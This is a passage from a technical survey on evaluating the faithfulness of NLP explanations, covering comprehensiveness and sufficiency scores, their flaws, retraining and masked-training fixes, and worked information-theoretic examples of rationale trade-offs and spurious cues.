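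### Texts unlike anything the model has seen

The main objection to these scores is that a text with words removed is unlike anything the model was trained on. When confidence falls, the score cannot distinguish whether the model has lost its evidence or is responding erratically to strange input.

There is good evidence that masked text is unlike the model's training data. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) compares a language model's internal representations of ordinary and masked texts. Masking moved the representations away from those of the original dataset, and masking more words moved them further. At the levels of masking needed to change the predicted class, the masked texts were often outside the training distribution.

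Blank texts give a simpler test. They contain no information apart from their length, so a model should predict the most common class. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) found in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse than this. The classifiers had learned some other response, which no training example had corrected. The normalised scores use this response to blank input as their reference point.

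Carton and colleagues found signs of the same mismatch in sufficiency tests. They tested RoBERTa on human rationales alone, once after training it on full texts and once after training it on rationales. Training on rationales gave higher accuracy on four of the six datasets, with a clear gain on e-SNLI. Some of the human rationales' apparent insufficiency therefore arose because the model had not been trained on such short inputs.

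Comparing a method with random removal partly controls for this problem, because random removal also produces odd texts, though they may not be equally odd. Removing a whole clause leaves a readable sentence, while removing the same number of scattered words leaves fragments. A method could therefore score higher merely because the text it leaves is harder for the model to process.

### A wrapper that inflates the scores

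*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how far this weakness can raise a score. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. The researchers left the classifier and its explanations unchanged, and added a wrapper that treats altered texts differently from ordinary ones.

The wrapper contains a second BERT model that classifies each input as a whole text, a rationale alone, or a text with its rationale removed. For the last two kinds, it also identifies the label that the rationale explains. The wrapper passes a whole text to the original classifier and returns that classifier's answer. It gives label y a probability of 1 when the input is a rationale for y, and 0 when the input is a text with its rationale for y removed.

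For example, a classifier might assign a probability of 0.7 to the positive label for "I like this movie. The acting is great." and 0.4 after the highlighted words are removed. The comprehensiveness score is the difference, 0.3. With the wrapper, the second probability becomes zero and the score rises to 0.7, although the prediction and the highlighted words are the same.

These are the results on Movies, with the top 10% of words as the rationale. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one.

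| Highlights | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 on the original reviews stayed at 92.4 throughout. Random highlights with the wrapper scored far higher than LIME did without it. They still had the lowest score of the four with the wrapper, probably because the detector was less accurate on them (85%, compared with 93% for attention). On two of the other four datasets, the detector also misclassified some ordinary texts, which lowered F1 by up to 1.5 points.

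The wrapper achieves nearly the best scores possible. Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency with its sign reversed, so that higher is better for both scores. Write c for the model's confidence p(ŷ|x) in the whole text. Then

sufficiency = p(ŷ|r) − c

comprehensiveness = c − p(ŷ|x∖r)

Adding the two lines removes c:

sufficiency + comprehensiveness = p(ŷ|r) − p(ŷ|x∖r)

The right-hand side is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 only if the model gives its prediction a probability of 1 given the rationale and 0 given the complement, which are the two values the wrapper returns. With LIME on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the sum was 1.00.

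Comprehensiveness can be at most c and sufficiency at most 1 − c. A more confident model therefore has a higher maximum comprehensiveness score and a lower maximum sufficiency score, regardless of its rationales. This is another reason for caution when comparing scores across models.

Nobody suggests that ordinary classifiers contain such a detector, and normal training gives them no reason to develop one. The wrapper is more damaging to leaderboards, where competitors submit their own models and can tune them for the score. When a researcher compares several explanation methods on one classifier trained in the usual way, the concern is the accidental strangeness of the altered texts. (Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a test meant to detect codes.)

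### Retraining after removal

One reply is to train a model on the altered texts. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a procedure for this called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher ranks the features of every training and test input with the explanation method being tested, then removes the top share of features from each input, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Repeating this for increasing shares produces a curve. A steep early fall in accuracy suggests that the method found features that mattered.

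On several large image datasets, many popular methods did no better than random rankings. Only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates did.

ROAR brings the score closer to the comprehensiveness condition. It trains a new model to predict the true label from complements, so the model's accuracy is a complement accuracy, and the removed features are a rationale of fixed length. The complements it is tested on also resemble its training data. However, ROAR measures a different model from the one that needs explaining. A feature may matter greatly to the original classifier even if a retrained one does well without it. DeYoung and colleagues reuse the existing model, and note this as the difference between their averaged scores and ROAR.

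Redundant evidence widens the gap. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a repeated feature is gone. A later variant of ROAR for text reduces this problem by reranking the remaining words after each removal, so that the second copy of a complaint can move to the top once the first is gone.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each combination of method and share of features removed, so comparing seven methods at five shares would take 175 training runs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR favours blurry attributions, which spread importance smoothly over neighbouring pixels. The pattern of removed features can also leak the label to the new model, and ROAR misses some kinds of encoding.

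### Training on masked texts from the start

A second reply is to change the original model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar fine-tune RoBERTa with half of each training batch left intact and words masked at random in the other half. They choose a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each masked text. Because the resulting classifier was trained on texts with any amount missing, researchers can measure it without retraining.

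On all 16 datasets, accuracy on whole texts stayed as high as with ordinary fine-tuning, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On blank texts, the new classifiers did at least as well as always guessing the most common class. In a statistical test on the models' internal values, texts masked according to an explanation were mostly consistent with the training distribution. Without the masked training, the same test usually rejected them. The test matters because explanations remove particular words, while the training masks were random. Passing it does not prove that the masked texts match the training distribution.

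Madsen and colleagues then mask the top-ranked words in steps, ranking the remaining words again after each step, and compare the drop in performance with the drop from random masking. They express the result as a percentage of what an explanation would achieve if performance immediately dropped to its level on blank text. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, one gradient method reached 40%. A method that masks each word in turn and records the effect reached 171%, and a search for the most damaging order of removal reached 187%.

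Percentages above 100 show that the earlier problem remains even when masked texts are familiar. A method exceeds 100 percent only by pushing performance below its level on blank texts. It removes the words that support the correct label and leaves those that oppose it, until the classifier predicts the opposite label. But a two-class model that is wrong more often than chance is still responding to label information in the complement, so this measure gives its highest scores to methods whose complements contain that information.

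Masked training brings a classifier's output closer to the true probability of the label given the remaining words. The classifier still does not learn how a particular explanation method chose the mask, so its output might not reflect label information encoded in the choice of words. Masked training also does not help with a model already deployed without it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company Guide Labs about its own model, makes this approach part of its definition of faithfulness. It calls an explanation faithful only if it meets two requirements. "Agreement" requires the explanation to predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal variables. "Validity" allows only changes that the model was trained on or explicitly regularised for. By this standard, a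 comprehensiveness score from an ordinary classifier is not evidence about faithfulness, because blanking out words is not a valid change for that classifier.

The language model Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked words, with anything from none to all of the text masked. Masked words are therefore a normal part of its input, so the effect of masking a word can measure how much that word contributed to an output. This extends the earlier fine-tuning method to pretraining. Requiring masked words to be a normal part of the input is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much masking of a given kind a model needs to have seen. Random masking can produce the complement of any particular rationale, but the chance of drawing that exact mask for a long text is tiny.

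### How researchers use the scores in 2026

The ERASER scores are still widely used, often in their original form. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) examined how removing attention layers from a language model to make it more efficient affects explanations. They removed up to 16 layers, one at a time, from five models with four to eight billion parameters. They computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency on eight datasets for LIME and for Kernel SHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, removing or keeping the top 10% to 50% of the words. The scores often got worse, and they could change considerably while accuracy held steady.

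Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning can make explanations less faithful in ways that accuracy does not reveal. Their results could also reflect changes in the models' confidence. They compare scores across models without normalising them, and they found that pruning also changed how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed a model's confidence given the whole text, so a model that merely became less confident could score lower with equally good explanations.

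Other researchers have adapted the scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the prediction changes when the most important parts of the input are removed, and averages the results over different numbers of removed parts. This count is less sensitive to a model's general level of confidence, but it misses a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.51, because the prediction stays the same. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses both scores and also calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) takes only the test texts and human rationales from ERASER, and uses them to check whether language models edit the passages that people consider relevant.

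Researchers do not agree that comprehensiveness is the right measure of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it among several measures that are not equivalent. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that anyone who picks a score must justify it by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons for the decision. Anyone evaluating such notices has to decide what a listed reason implies about the model, which altered applications would test that implication, and how to combine the results.

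*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) shows how much can depend on this choice. Namazov et al. used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without to train a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They then extracted rationales with MaRC, the mask search of Brinner and Zarrieß, and with ISR. ISR tries seven ways of scoring words and, for each case, keeps the rationale whose removal changes the prediction most.

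MaRC had the highest normalised comprehensiveness, at 0.78, and ISR came second with 0.62. Both methods had an advantage because they choose words largely for the effect of removing them, which is what the score measures. Random words scored 0.45. Some of that may be because rises in confidence were set to zero, and some may be because the classifier was not trained on documents with passages missing.

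Other measurements gave a different order. With the rationales removed, the classifier's F1 was 0.44 for MaRC and 0.52 for ISR, compared with 0.54 when random words were removed, so ISR was almost no better than chance by this measure. LIME did best, at 0.41. The researchers also ran ROAR, which removes the same share of words for every method, so longer rationales have no advantage. Plain attention weights did best on ROAR, and ISR did better than MaRC.

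One legal expert marked the important facts in ten cases in which the court had found a violation. A second expert saw only the highlights from the first expert, ISR and MaRC, and judged whether each set supported the court's finding and whether it was sufficient to reach it. ISR's highlights failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or "000.8. on 28". The first expert selected whole paragraphs or long passages, but used fewer words in total than MaRC.

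These verdicts concern plausibility and come from one person and ten cases. They do not show that the rationales misrepresent the classifier, which may well base its predictions on dates and broken phrases. The high scores don't confirm this, because a classifier that handles incomplete documents badly could show the same falls in confidence. Namazov and colleagues conclude that systems whose predictions lack real legal grounds are unsuitable for decisions that a court must justify, which holds under either explanation of the scores.

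## Trade-offs with sufficiency and rationale length

Whether a rationale can meet the comprehensiveness condition depends largely on how many words it may contain. A small example lets us work out the connection exactly.

### Three cues for one label

Suppose positive and negative beer reviews are equally common, and every review has the same layout. The third word describes the beer's colour, the sixth its head and the ninth its lacing, each as "good" or "poor". Given the label, each cue independently agrees with it with probability 0.8. The other words are filler. The mask of a generator that always selects the same positions therefore carries no information about the label.

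One cue leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label. With two cues, the uncertainty depends on whether they agree. They agree in 68% of reviews, and the label then matches them with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, which leaves 0.323 bits. In the other 32% they cancel out, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.68 · 0.323 + 0.32 · 1, or 0.540 bits. The same calculation for three cues gives 0.406 bits.

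Every cue that enters the rationale leaves the complement, so the complement's values are the same four in reverse order.

| Cues selected | H(Y\|R) | H(Y\|R^c) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.406 | −0.594 |
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.540 | −0.182 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.722 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 1 | 0.594 |

The comprehensiveness condition requires a gap of at least the margin h. For a positive margin up to 0.182 bits, the shortest rationale that passes has two cues. For a margin between 0.182 and 0.594 bits, the rationale must include all three cues. No rationale can meet a larger margin, because the whole review contains only 0.594 bits of information about the label.

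A word limit can make the condition impossible to meet even when h is modest. With a limit of two words, h can be at most 0.182. With a limit of one word, no honest selection can meet any positive margin, because the two cues left over are always more informative than the one selected.

Under the one-word limit, a code scores better than an honest selection. Suppose the generator counts how many of the three cues are "good" and selects one of four filler words to signal the count. The count contains everything the review reveals about the label, so H(Y|R) is 0.406. The complement still has all three cues, so H(Y|R^c) is also 0.406 and the gap is zero. An honest one-word rationale has a higher H(Y|R), 0.722, and a gap of −0.182. The code therefore has the lower loss in the three-player game, whatever weight the designer gives to comprehensiveness.

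### When the cues repeat each other exactly

Now suppose that each cue always agrees with the label. A single cue is then sufficient, since it leaves no uncertainty about the label. But the complement also determines the label as long as it contains at least one cue, so the gaps for rationales with zero, one, two and three cues are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Comprehensiveness therefore requires all three cues in the rationale, although the second and third add no information about the label for a reader who has the first.

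A one-word rationale that gives a genuine reason for the label therefore gets the same score as a degenerate one that merely encodes the label. The penalty meant for such codes applies equally to a generator that selects one good reason and nothing more.

The gap also doesn't increase with partial progress when the cues are exact copies. In the noisy version, each additional cue widens it by roughly 0.4 bits. With exact copies, going from one cue to two changes neither entropy but increases the length penalty, so the generator benefits only if it selects the remaining two cues together. If a text made the same point ten times, the generator would need to select all ten copies, and one that samples masks at random would rarely do so.

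Ordinary reviews probably fall between these two versions. A reviewer who calls a beer "gross" and then compares it to swamp water repeats the verdict but also adds a detail.

### Diminishing returns from each further word

Moving a cue W from the complement to the rationale affects the gap in two ways. It lowers the uncertainty left by the rationale, and raises the uncertainty left by the complement. With fixed positions, the gap grows by

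I(Y;W|R) + I(Y;W|R^c without W)

where R is the rationale before the move. In the noisy example, the amounts in bits are:

| Cue added | Fall in H(Y\|R) | Rise in H(Y\|R^c) | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Each additional cue helps the predictor less, so a generator trained only on the predictor's loss gains little by selecting the third and last cue. But removing that cue from the complement, the unselected text, weakens prediction from the complement the most. A comprehensiveness term therefore gives the generator its largest reward for selecting a cue that sufficiency barely rewards.

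Returns to sufficiency must diminish whenever the cues are independent given the label. In that case

I(Y;W|R) = H(W|R) − H(W|Y)

The second term is fixed, and the first can only shrink as the rationale grows, because a longer rationale makes W easier to predict.

*Breaking Free from MMI* objects to training on maximum mutual information (MMI) alone mainly because the returns diminish. For example, a comment may contain both "The food is very delicious" and "and I like it very much". Either half is enough to indicate a positive label, so a generator that has found one gains almost nothing by finding the other. The paper also attributes the diminishing returns to the sigmoid function applied to the predictor's output, which flattens out near 0 and 1, so the gradients become small once the predictor is confident.

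The paper also states that returns do not always diminish. For example, once a generator has selected "good", adding "not" can be worth more than selecting "not" alone.

To measure the effect, the researchers took beer reviews in which people had marked the words about aroma. They replaced some of the marked words with random words from elsewhere in the same review and gave the result to a trained predictor. As the share of marked words kept rose, accuracy increased and the loss fell, but both changes slowed once the share passed about 60%. The researchers ran the same test on three other sets of beer and hotel reviews.

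I think the effect is real, but the 60% figure may partly reflect how the predictor was trained. The standard model's own rationales for aroma had a precision of 67%, so its predictor had probably adapted to rationales in which about a third of the words were off topic. A predictor trained on complete rationales might level off at a different point.

The paper's remedy replaces the generator's prediction loss with a reward for rationales whose vector representation in the predictor has a large norm (length). This norm kept growing as the share of genuine words approached 100%. With rationales held to about 15% of the text, F1 against human highlights rose from 66.5 to 72.7 for appearance and from 65.8 to 68.7 for aroma. Combining the new reward with the old loss raised the scores further, to 75.2 and 71.3. This objective has no term for the unselected text, so it encourages the generator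 to find more evidence within its length limit but doesn't test whether any remains outside the rationale.

### Setting the margin, the weight and the word limit

The margin h, the weight λ_g on the comprehensiveness penalty, and the word limit largely determine the balance in the three-player game. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports word limits but not the values of h or the weights.

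The word limit matters most. If it is too high, the generator can select the whole text, which is sufficient and has the largest possible gap. If it is too low, even a rationale with no hidden label information has to leave some evidence unselected. This seems to have happened on AskUbuntu, where the limit of a fifth of each question was too small to include all the informative words.

A margin that is too low has two costs. With h = 0.1 in the noisy example, two cues already pass, and the generator gets no further credit for removing the third from the complement. A low margin also makes codes cheap, because a code with a gap of zero incurs a penalty of only λ_g · h. Under a two-word limit, the totals for h up to 0.182 are

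honest: 0.540

code: 0.406 + λ_g · h

At h = 0.182, the honest rationale wins if λ_g is above about 0.73. At h = 0.05, λ_g has to exceed 2.7.

If h exceeds the largest reachable gap, the penalty can never reach zero, and raising h further adds the same amount to the loss of every candidate. Going from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore not change which rationale is best. But no complement would ever be uninformative enough to remove the penalty, so in real text the generator would keep adding ever weaker correlates of the label, including spurious cues, until it reached the length limit.

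The weight λ_g matters when the terms conflict. If it is too small, a code or a minimal rationale wins, as above. A very large weight does less damage to sufficiency than one might expect, because the predictor's loss also appears inside the comprehensiveness penalty. While that penalty is active, the terms to minimise are

(1 + λ_g) L_p − λ_g L_comp

The generator will therefore never reduce the predictor's information by a full bit to remove one bit from the complement. The greater danger is that a large weight rewards the generator more for exploiting the complement predictor's mistakes.

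Some designs penalize each selected word instead of limiting how many can be selected. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 bits per cue in the noisy example. Without a comprehensiveness term, selecting one cue is best, because a second would lower the predictor's loss by only 0.18 bits. With λ_g = 1, the best number is two for a margin of h = 0.1 and three for h = 0.5. The margin thus determines how many cues the generator selects, unless the penalty is high enough to make it stop earlier.

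In their work on personal attacks, Carton and colleagues found that they had to raise the length penalty when they added a complement predictor. They fixed the weight on the new term at 1, reasoning that it matters only relative to the length penalty because selecting more words almost never makes predictions worse. Rationales agreed best with human highlights at a length penalty of 0.0006 per word without the new term and 0.0015 with it. Keeping the lower penalty would presumably have produced rationales that were too long, so a comparison that keeps the length penalty fixed could make a complement predictor seem worse than it is.

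They could tune for agreement because students had marked the attacks in a development set. Tuning for accuracy, as Yu and colleagues did, is riskier. In the noisy example with a two-word limit, the code allows 89.6% accuracy and the honest rationale only 80%, so tuning for accuracy would favour settings that produce the code.

Using accuracy instead of entropy, as Yu and colleagues do in the generator's reward, also changes which rationales pass. The best possible accuracy is 50% with no cues, 80% with one or two, and 89.6% with three. A second cue doesn't help because the predictor can only guess when two cues disagree. The gaps for rationales with zero, one, two and three cues are therefore −39.6, 0, 0 and 39.6 points. The two-cue rationale, which passes with entropy at margins up to 0.182 bits, now fails at every positive margin, and its gap is the same as the code's.

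For a real dataset, the loss of a predictor trained on full texts gives a rough ceiling for h. Training models at several word limits and comparing the two losses at each would show how long rationales must be for the gap to be positive. With a single limit chosen in advance, one can't tell whether a poor gap comes from a bad generator or from a word limit that is too low.

### Explanations that the two scores rank in opposite orders

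For a model that is already trained, the most sufficient rationale may not be the most comprehensive, even among rationales of the same length.

Shanklin and colleagues imagine a credit applicant who has a short credit history and already uses much of the available credit. Together these two factors raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Removing either one would eliminate the whole increase, so each scores high on comprehensiveness. Keeping only one would add nothing, so neither is sufficient. The opposite happens if a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is present. Either factor is then sufficient, but removing only one changes nothing.

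Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two ERASER scores can reverse a ranking outright. Their model has four features, all present in the input, and the two explanations each select two of them. Scaled to probabilities, the model's outputs are:

| Features the model receives | Probability of the predicted class |
|---|---|
| All four | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 |
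| 1 and 2 | 0.05 |

The first explanation selects features 2 and 3. Its sufficiency score is 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65, and its comprehensiveness score is 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75. The second selects features 3 and 4, and scores 0.70 on sufficiency and 0.95 on comprehensiveness. Since lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness, the first explanation is better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness.

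The reversal occurs because the model is more confident when given the first explanation than the second, and also more confident when given the first explanation's complement than the second's. It doesn't require an unusual model, since adding a feature to this one never lowers the probability. The bound of 1 doesn't prevent it either, because when lower is better for sufficiency, the bound applies to comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which is only 0.10 for the first explanation and 0.25 for the second.

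A single constructed case proves only that reversals are possible. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency moved in opposite directions throughout a large experiment. They gave two language models texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Each model had to choose a label, copy the evidence from the text, and explain its answer in either the text's language or English. They measured comprehensiveness as the share of texts for which masking the evidence changed the label, and sufficiency as the share for which the evidence alone preserved it, so higher was better for both.

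When the explanation had to be in English, comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. For one model on Hindi sentence pairs from e-SNLI, comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 to 0.461 and sufficiency rose from 0.253 to 0.387. Accuracy hardly changed.

In one example, a woman took an umbrella because it was raining. When explaining in Hindi, the model cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking both changed its answer. When explaining in English, it cited only the rain, and masking the rain didn't change its answer because the umbrella was still in the text.

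Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the English explanations cite passages that are enough to support the label on their own but that the model doesn't need. The figures also allow another interpretation. If the instruction to write in English made a model less likely to change its label when any words were masked, comprehensiveness would fall and sufficiency would rise. In most of the reported results, the two shares add up to between 0.85 and 1, which is roughly what such a general sensitivity to masking would produce. Masking random passages of the same length would help to separate the two interpretations. Their advice to report both scores is sensible under either one, because sufficiency alone would have suggested that English explanations were better.

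Another response is to search for explanations that balance sufficiency and necessity. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats the two properties as incomplete but complementary, and combines them in one objective with a balance that the user must choose. Changing the balance revealed important sets of features that a search for either property alone would miss.

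Shanklin and colleagues hold that the purpose of the explanation has to guide that choice. They treat faithfulness as a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A list of selected words is not a definite claim, because it could mean either that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to support it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency the second, so the two scores can disagree even when both measurements are sound.

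They apply this to US lenders' credit-refusal notices. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which would split the joint effect of 4 equally between the short credit history and the heavy credit use, giving 2 to each. If missed payments contribute 3 and recent credit inquiries 2.5, a notice with two reasons names those two. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

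This counts against the procedure if the notice is supposed to help people correct errors or qualify next time. But ranking each factor by the effect of removing it alone also fails, because when either of two factors is enough for the penalty, neither gets credit. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the notice's purpose doesn't settle how to treat such combinations. The purpose still narrows the choice, which is useful because a lender could otherwise pick whichever score made its notices look best.

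### The case for short rationales and the case for complete ones

The usual argument for short rationales is that people can quickly read them and see what mattered. Keeping them short also forces the generator to be selective, since a rationale that includes most of the text gives little information about which words were important. When evidence is redundant, one clear reason may be enough for a reader to judge whether a prediction is sensible.

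A fixed rationale length can be longer than some texts need. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) chose a separate length for each text and compared the resulting rationales with fixed-length ones. The flexible rationales were shorter on average and nearly as sufficient, and in most cases they had better comprehensiveness scores.

The last result would be impossible under the entropy condition if the masks revealed nothing, because removing more words can't make the complement more informative. A fixed classifier, however, can become more confident when a longer rationale is removed, because the extra words may include some that count against the prediction. The result is therefore a good reason to avoid padding a rationale, but it doesn't show that the shorter rationales left less evidence in the complement.

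Very short rationales can also fail to help their human readers. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model that extracts rationales of any chosen length. They took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and asked crowd workers to guess each label from the model's rationale alone. For comparison, other workers saw random words of the same total length. No worker judged the same review twice.

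With 10% of the text, the workers were right 61% of the time with rationales and 63% with random words, so the rationales didn't help. With 40%, the F1 for the workers' guesses was about 0.80 with rationales and 0.70 with random words. Their accuracy with rationales began to level off around that length, while earlier work on the same dataset had mostly extracted 10% to 30%.

Shen and colleagues also show a case in which a model predicts the right label from the word "life-affirming", although that word doesn't reflect the reviewer's opinion. A predictor can learn to use such a fragment to predict the label, but a human reader can rely only on its ordinary meaning.

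The study covers one kind of text and one extraction model, so 40% is not a general recommendation. In its random baseline, workers who saw a random half of the words had an F1 of 0.70 for negative reviews and 0.79 for positive ones. The other half was also random, so it would presumably have served them about as well. Film reviews evidently repeat their verdicts so often that the text left out of a short rationale is very likely to contain information about the label.

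Matching the length of human highlights doesn't resolve the trade-off either. In their study of human rationales, Carton and colleagues point out that researchers commonly treat human highlights as the standard for a good rationale, even though a model that reproduces them may still get low sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores.

Completeness matters most when each piece of evidence has its own consequences. For a moderator reviewing an abusive comment, each insult may be a separate violation, even if one would justify removing the comment. Carton and colleagues found more than one attack in 29% of the abusive comments in their annotated set, so a minimal rationale would often omit an attack.

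Even there, the complement predictor helped less than it first appears. The model found more of the highlighted words, but the share of attacks in which it found at least one word rose only from 86% to 87%. It was mostly selecting more words from attacks that the earlier version had already partly found. If a moderator only needs a pointer to each insult, the shorter rationales would have done almost as well. Carton and colleagues leave open whether highlights as complete as human ones are best for moderation, and say that only experiments with human subjects can answer that.

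## Spurious cues in the complement

A complete rationale should contain every reason for the label, but the comprehensiveness condition penalizes leaving out any word that helps predict the label, whether or not the word is a reason. An unselected spurious cue, which only correlates with the label in the data, lowers H(Y|R^c) just as an unselected reason would, so the generator can improve its score by moving the cue into the rationale.

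The relation-classification sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans looks like an example of this. The marked entities are "software" and "company", and the label is that the software is the company's product. Yu and colleagues note in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that these two words would have been a sufficient rationale. The two-player model selected little more than that, "a software company to", while the three-player model added "working for" and the separate word "loans".

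The dataset bias that Yu and colleagues suspect is plausible. With only 7,000 training sentences for 19 labels, the average label has fewer than 370 examples, so a word like "loans" could easily appear more often with one label by chance. "Working" may correlate more reliably with a label, since people work for the companies that make things. A complement predictor can learn either correlation. One printed sentence doesn't prove that the third player caused the problem, but its penalty rewards this behaviour.

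Training for sufficiency alone has a similar weakness. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) describes a text with three parts that can all correlate highly with the label, though only one is a plausible explanation. Maximising mutual information favours whichever part predicts the label best.

### The remaining-discrepancy criterion

In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose judging a selection only by the text it leaves out. Their generator searches for the words whose removal most changes the label probabilities given the remaining text. They call this maximising the remaining discrepancy (MRD).

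The argument reuses the causal graph from the group's 2023 paper, *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*. A text consists of the real reasons C, spurious cues S and noise N. In a beer review labelled for appearance, the comments on appearance are C and those on taste are S. The only path from S to the label Y runs back to a hidden factor, such as a reputable brand, and then forward through C. Once C is known, that path is blocked, and the taste comments add nothing:

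P(Y|C,S,N) = P(Y|C,N) = P(Y|C,S) = P(Y|C)

If the generator selects the noise N or the spurious cue S, the complement still contains C, and the label has the same probabilities given the complement as given the whole text. The probabilities change only when the generator selects C. The discrepancy is therefore zero for N and S and positive for C.

Under mutual information, by contrast, S scores better than N. A generator that starts by selecting filler can improve its score by moving to either taste or appearance, and it may get stuck on taste. Earlier methods add a penalty for spurious cues, but Liu and colleagues argue that its weight is hard to set, because the cue still scores better than filler if the weight is too small, and the penalty obscures the difference between filler and real reasons if it is too large. *Invariant Rationalization* also requires dividing the dataset into environments,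 which takes prior knowledge of the cues. MRD gives cues and filler the same score without a penalty to tune.

To apply the criterion, Liu and colleagues train one predictor on both whole texts and complements. The generator then maximises the divergence between the predictor's two outputs, within the usual constraints on length and continuity. No network trains on the rationale, so none can learn to read a code the generator hides there. In the original design, the unselected words could not influence what the predictor did with the rationale, but training the predictor on whole texts and complements removes that guarantee. The results tables do not include classification accuracy.

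### How the discrepancy relates to comprehensiveness

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the paper prints both orders. The introduction, the training objective and the code use KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|R^c)), while two equations in the derivation have the reverse. The causal argument works either way, because both versions are zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. Only the first leads to conditional entropy, though. The complement is computed from the text, so averaging over all texts and labels gives

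average KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|R^c)) = average of [log₂ p(Y|X) − log₂ p(Y|R^c)] = H(Y|R^c) − H(Y|X)

(The reverse order would give infinity whenever the text settles the label and the complement doesn't.)

The data fix H(Y|X), so maximising the discrepancy means maximising H(Y|R^c), which is the left-hand side of the comprehensiveness condition. The gap in that condition is the discrepancy minus the rationale's shortfall in sufficiency:

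H(Y|R^c) − H(Y|R) = [H(Y|R^c) − H(Y|X)] − [H(Y|R) − H(Y|X)]

For a sufficient rationale, the two are equal. MRD is therefore close to the adversarial half of the three-player game, but it has no predictor for the rationale and no margin at which the generator can stop. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Yu and colleagues had already used the unselected words, but say they did so to supplement the main objective, not to find causes. This describes the purposes fairly, but both methods use the same quantity.

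The same algebra applies to the group's 2023 criterion, which minimises KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|R)). The average of this divergence is H(Y|R) − H(Y|X), so with perfect predictors, minimising it would be the same as maximising mutual information. Any practical advantage must therefore come from how the networks train.

### Once the reasons are gone

The claim that a spurious cue counts as noise depends on C still being in the complement. To see what happens afterwards, we can use the numerical model that Liu and colleagues borrow from the 2023 paper, now with appearance as the label. The brand is equally likely to be good or poor, and each link in the graph holds with probability 0.9. Suppose that each review has one word on appearance, one on taste and one filler word, always in the same positions, so that the mask gives nothing away. In bits:

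| Words selected | H(Y\|R) | H(Y\|R^c) | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Appearance | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Appearance and filler | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Appearance and taste | 0.47 | 1 | 0.53 |

With a limit of one word, the criterion correctly selects appearance, which scores 0.33 bits, while taste scores no higher than filler. With a limit of two words, it selects both appearance and taste. Removing the comment on appearance unblocks the path through the brand, so the comment on taste then predicts the label. Removing the comment on taste as well adds 0.20 bits to the score, whereas removing filler instead adds nothing.

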